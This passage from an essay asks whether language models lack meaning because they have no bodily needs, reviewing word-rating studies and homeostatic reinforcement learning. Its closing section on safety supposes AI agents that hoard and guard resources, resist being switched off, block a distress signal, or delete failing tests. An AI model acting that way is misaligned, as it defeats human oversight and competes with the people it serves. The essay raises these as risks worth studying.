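3. By acting on the world, the animal constantly tests its model.
4. Such testing is essential to developing genuine understanding.
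5. Generative AI systems learn passively, without such testing.

It follows that these systems lack an essential basis for understanding.

The fifth step describes pretraining well but current agents badly, because agents also learn from the results of their own actions. The argument could still apply to a model that has only been pretrained, if the fourth step is true.

That step is the hardest to defend, because astronomers understand a good deal about how stars burn although nobody has ever altered a star to see what happens. A supporter of the argument can correctly reply that astronomers choose where to point their telescopes and rely on physics that other people learned by experiment. But this means that a person can use the results of other people's interventions. Lampinen's language model did something similar when it solved new puzzles after reading examples of other experiments,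 with explanations.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that understanding requires action. A coding agent can correct its guess by running tests, whether or not it has anything to lose. Someone who thinks that understanding also requires needs has to add another premise, perhaps that only a creature with needs has any reason to care which guess is correct.

Cisek went further in his 2026 interview. According to the host's summary on Giants Shoulder, he holds that language models are "Eliza on steroids" and "100% illusion", and can never have meaning. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. The comparison is a fair warning that people readily see a mind behind fluent text. But current models can find bugs in code and prove theorems, which ELIZA could not. Because that competence is real,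 any illusion would have to be the impression that something matters to them.

The same notes group ChatGPT with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as lacking the same thing. AlphaFold's predictions are often right, though nobody supposes that proteins matter to it, so a system can evidently track facts about the world without having a stake in them. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on how one defines the word.

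Cisek also discusses language as persuasion, using the example of a baby who cries to get fed and so controls its hunger through another person. A language model's reply can also change what people do, but the model has no internal need like hunger that prompts it to reply.

### How models rate words

If concepts depend on the body, models trained on text should match people best on features of words that have little to do with sensing or moving. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the instructions that people had received in two earlier surveys. One survey asked about features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. The other asked how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, including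 sensation inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

| Features | Model comparisons | Model agreed about as well as people did |
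|---|---|---|
| 7 non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| 6 sensory | 24 | 4 |
| 5 motor | 20 | 2 |

All six of the sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. GPT-3.5 had learned only from text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the size of the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people's average ratings, both models scored above 0.90 for pleasantness. For how visual a thing is, GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. For actions of the foot and leg, they scored 0.38 and 0.58.

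GPT-4's gains over an earlier model trained only on text were largest for features closely related to vision. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the gains, which suggests that training on images helped. But it accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM, which was also trained only on text, and the companies changed much else between these models.

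The embodied view predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. People seldom write down which muscles they use to smell a flower, so text may contain less about movement. And, as Xu and colleagues point out, people born with little or no sight can represent colours much as sighted people do, so a missing sense doesn't always leave a large gap in someone's concepts.

The gap also narrows without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and tested whether the model and people treated the same words as similar. On English words, agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577, so the model was not just memorising answers for particular English words.

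The model may have had the information already, or it may have just learned to fill in a questionnaire. The second reading has some support, because a model that Wu and colleagues trained on similar information in a question-and-answer format improved much less at giving ratings. In either case, a model without a body can learn to rate "running" much as a runner does, so ratings are a poor test of whether meaning requires a body.

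In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on two tasks. The models rated words directly, and they also listed whatever properties or situations came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the listed answers into sensory and motor experience, feelings and internal states, social matters, and mere verbal associations. In the rating task, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. In the free task, the best model reached only 0.38, compared with about 0.97.

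The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and internal states. Larger models gave better ratings but did no better at the free task. This is the best evidence here for the idea that people's abstract concepts draw on feelings that models don't have. But models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people, so some of the gap comes from turning a model into an assistant. Different associations also don't have to reflect different meanings, since a judge and a prisoner would list different things for "justice" and still mean the same thing by the word.

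### Referring without a body

Philosophers have a standard argument that a speaker can refer to something without ever having had contact with it. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell the trees apart. A language model's "elm" also comes from people who had seen elms, so perhaps it refers to elms for the same reason.

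A parrot could pick up the word too, but unlike Putnam, it couldn't ask a gardener which tree was the elm and correct itself. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds* argues that language models actively use language to interact with the world and learn about it, even though people have more senses and are grounded differently. This seems right for a model that asks questions and acts on the replies, but less convincing for one that only continues a text.

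Text may also contain more information about the world than the dictionary example suggests. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* mentions the hypothesis that people encode facts about the world in how they use words. It reports that four models' ratings of 695 words that children learn early closely matched people's ratings, on features such as how concrete a thing is and how easily a body can interact with it.

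Training on images addresses the dictionary problem more directly. A model that can pick out the elm in a new photograph has connected the word to what an elm looks like. It is hard to argue that such a model's symbols lead only to other symbols, though Pezzulo and colleagues could still call its learning passive because the model didn't choose where to point the camera.

Training on consequences also answers the objection that models are passive. If a model writes a command, receives output showing that a file is gone, and gets a low score, its later use of "delete" reflects what deleting does. That doesn't show that the loss of the file matters to the model. Hunger matters to an animal for as long as it lives. The score changes the network during training, but afterwards there may be no score, and nothing in the model that has to stay within limits for it to keep working.

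*The Problem of Meaning* takes a position in between. It starts from the enactive approach in cognitive science, in which values and goals can come from patterns of sensing and acting that sustain themselves. A machine might have such patterns without needing food. The paper defends active inference as a way to model these patterns mathematically, against critics who think it is incompatible with the enactive approach. *What active inference still can't do* rejects the related claim that active inference explains how an animal picks out what is relevant. So it is far from settled whether the mathematics captures what makes something matter.

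### Needs, consciousness and interests

Someone can think that needs are necessary for meaning but not for consciousness, or the reverse. Cisek argues that they are necessary for meaning, as do Lynn and colleagues. Putnam's argument counts against this claim if "meaning" is reference, but it doesn't show that the elm matters to the speaker.

Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi made the best-known recent argument against conscious AI in *Nature* in 2026, concluding that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" (quoted in Fleming, 2026, *Unconscious by default?*). They separate consciousness from intelligence, question whether running the right program is enough for consciousness, and appeal to theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Their argument does not rely on whether a system has needs. If the material determines whether a system is conscious,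 giving a silicon robot a need, such as keeping its battery charged, would not help make it conscious.

Fleming disputes the first part. Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that it includes anything cognitive science can measure in a machine. It is then hard to see what a machine could do that would be evidence of consciousness.

Others think that neither biology nor needs are required. Hammond (2026), in *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, argues that existing models already have an inner life. According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, the neuroscientist studies how an information-processing system comes to conclude that it has inner experience. His theory attributes this to the brain's simplified description of its own attention, which a machine without needs could presumably also have. Cisek rejects the suggestion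 that Claude might be conscious, which the interview notes attribute to Richard Dawkins. But he seems to regard consciousness as a matter of degree, since the notes list segments on whether a single-celled paramecium is conscious and why there is no line between "a lump of cells and you".

A system has interests if things can go well or badly for it in a way that counts morally. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. On that view, a tree needs water but has no interest in getting it, and an unconscious robot with a low battery has no interest in being recharged. Kenneth Goodpaster disagreed about the tree and argued that being alive is enough to count morally. Neither view requires every system with interests to have bodily needs. By Singer's standard, a conscious program that enjoyed music would have interests even if it needed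 nothing.

The case that meaning requires needs is therefore strongest for the sense of meaning Cisek cares about, in which something matters to the creature itself. Building a machine with needs would be one way to find out whether he is right, and researchers have worked out how to start building one.

### How to build a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides which results earn a reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead calculates the reward from the machine's internal state. Homeostasis is how living things keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines reward as the approximate ability of an outcome to restore this internal balance.

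Let h be the current state, say the level of stored food, and h* its set point, which is the reference value. The drive D is the distance between them. If the agent takes in an amount K, its reward r is the fall in drive:

D(h) = |h* − h|

r = D(h) − D(h + K)

With a set point of 10 and a state of 6, the drive is 4.

| Intake | New state | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
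| 8 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 6 | −2 |

An intake of 8 earns nothing because it leaves the agent as far above the set point as it was below. At the set point, any intake earns a negative reward. The fuller formula in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* can raise the distance to a power. If the drive is the distance squared, the same food is worth more to a hungrier agent. One unit earns 7 for an agent that is 4 short (16 − 9) but only 1 for an agent that is 1 short. The paper uses the theory to explain why animals' dopamine responses to salt depend on whether they are short of salt.

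When an agent has several needs, its drive is its distance from the set point in a space with one dimension per need. An agent that is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water is at a distance of 5, by the Pythagorean theorem. Drinking 3 units would reduce the distance to 4, for a reward of 1, while eating 4 would reduce it to 3, for a reward of 2. If the agent can do only one of them now, eating gives the larger reward.

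One might worry that such an agent would starve itself in order to enjoy eating. It wouldn't, because getting hungry costs as much as eating later earns. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards for less, by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, falling from 10 to 6 costs 4 now, and returning to 10 on the next step is worth only 3.6. More generally, if D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, adding up all the rewards gives

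total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low. An agent that learns to maximise this kind of reward is therefore learning to be a feedback controller, and it can learn to act before a shortage arrives.

### From a number to a need

So far the "need" is a number in a program, and a programmer could label it "hunger" or "score" without changing what the agent does. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that designers tie such numbers to the machine's survival. They suggested using soft robotics to build the machine's body from flexible materials that can carry many sensors and suffer damage. A robot that had to keep this body intact would have its own reason to value one action over another, and they thought it might have something equivalent to feelings.

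*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) includes part of this idea in its definition of vulnerability, which is that an agent's condition affects its ability to look after that condition. For example, a robot with a low battery might move more slowly and take longer to reach its charger. The battery level is then a less arbitrary number, because it affects what the robot can do next, but a critic could still say that the robot won't mind if it stops working.

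Most of the work so far tests behaviour in simple settings. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that split an agent into independent sub-agents, each of which learned to satisfy one need. The sub-agents competed over what to do next, much as possible actions compete in Cisek's theory. According to the original study's title, having such "multiple selves" helps agents explore and adapt to changing worlds. The review also cites work on a robot that learns integrated behaviour from homeostasis, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the method to feeding over long periods.

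The regulated quantity needn't be physical. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes treating a system's uncertainty as an internal state to regulate, so that it could change the system's goals or how fast it learns. A language model could have such a "need" without a body. This probably wouldn't meet Cisek's standard, since nothing happens to the model if it stays uncertain.

### Would a machine with needs be safer?

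An article in The Transmitter, *What AI can learn from hunger*, argues that AI safety could learn from brains, where a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Needs with set points also seem to have an advantage over open-ended goals. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each unit of food it collects gains 1,000 from 1,000 units, while the agent in the table can gain at most 4 and loses reward if it takes in too much.

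That limits what the agent consumes, but not what it does to protect its supply. People can eat only a limited amount, yet they have fought wars over farmland. Suppose the agent is at its set point and there is a 1 per cent chance that tomorrow's supply will fail and leave it 4 short. Its expected loss is 0.04. If hoarding food outside its body would reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent, its expected loss would fall to 0.004, so hoarding is worthwhile whenever the loss from doing it is less than 0.036. Guarding the hoard would reduce the risk a little further.

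A system must also have the right needs. Byrnes expects future AI to have a brain-like design, with a learner and a fixed set of drives. The Asterisk essay describes the challenge as making those drives produce prosocial motives instead of selfish ones. If today's language models turn out to be enough without such a design, as many AI researchers believe, his theory has much less to offer AI safety.

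A designer could make another agent's distress part of an agent's own drive. Suppose agent A is 1 unit short of food, agent B is 5 units short, and drive is the square of the shortage. If A's drive depends only on its own shortage, giving B one unit raises it from 1 to 4, so A keeps the food. If A's drive also includes half of B's, it starts at 13.5 (1 + 12.5) and falls to 12 (4 + 8) when A gives the unit away, so A shares. Observing B's hunger would not change A's choice unless helping B also helped A. The *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* experiments include a condition in which agents can observe a partner's internal state.

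An agent that responds to a signal of B's distress has the same weakness as the coding agent that could delete its failing tests. It can block the signal instead of feeding B.

Cisek's objection is more basic. According to the notes to his interview, he questions whether anyone should want to build a machine that wants things, and warns that real intelligence would be "a competitor we should fear". A robot that has to keep itself charged and in repair needs electricity and materials that people also need. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because that would push its most important variables out of range.

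A designer could avoid much of this by giving the machine a controlled variable outside itself, such as a patient's blood sugar. The machine would then have a stake in its own survival only because it can't regulate blood sugar while it is switched off. But it would also lack needs of its own, which Cisek thinks meaning requires. On his theory, the needs that would make words meaningful to a machine would also make it a rival to people.

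Leaving needs out doesn't remove the danger, though. According to the same notes, the real danger lies in "the agentic systems that come next". An agent can pursue a goal that somebody typed in without wanting anything for itself. If the goal requires electricity, the agent will compete for electricity too.
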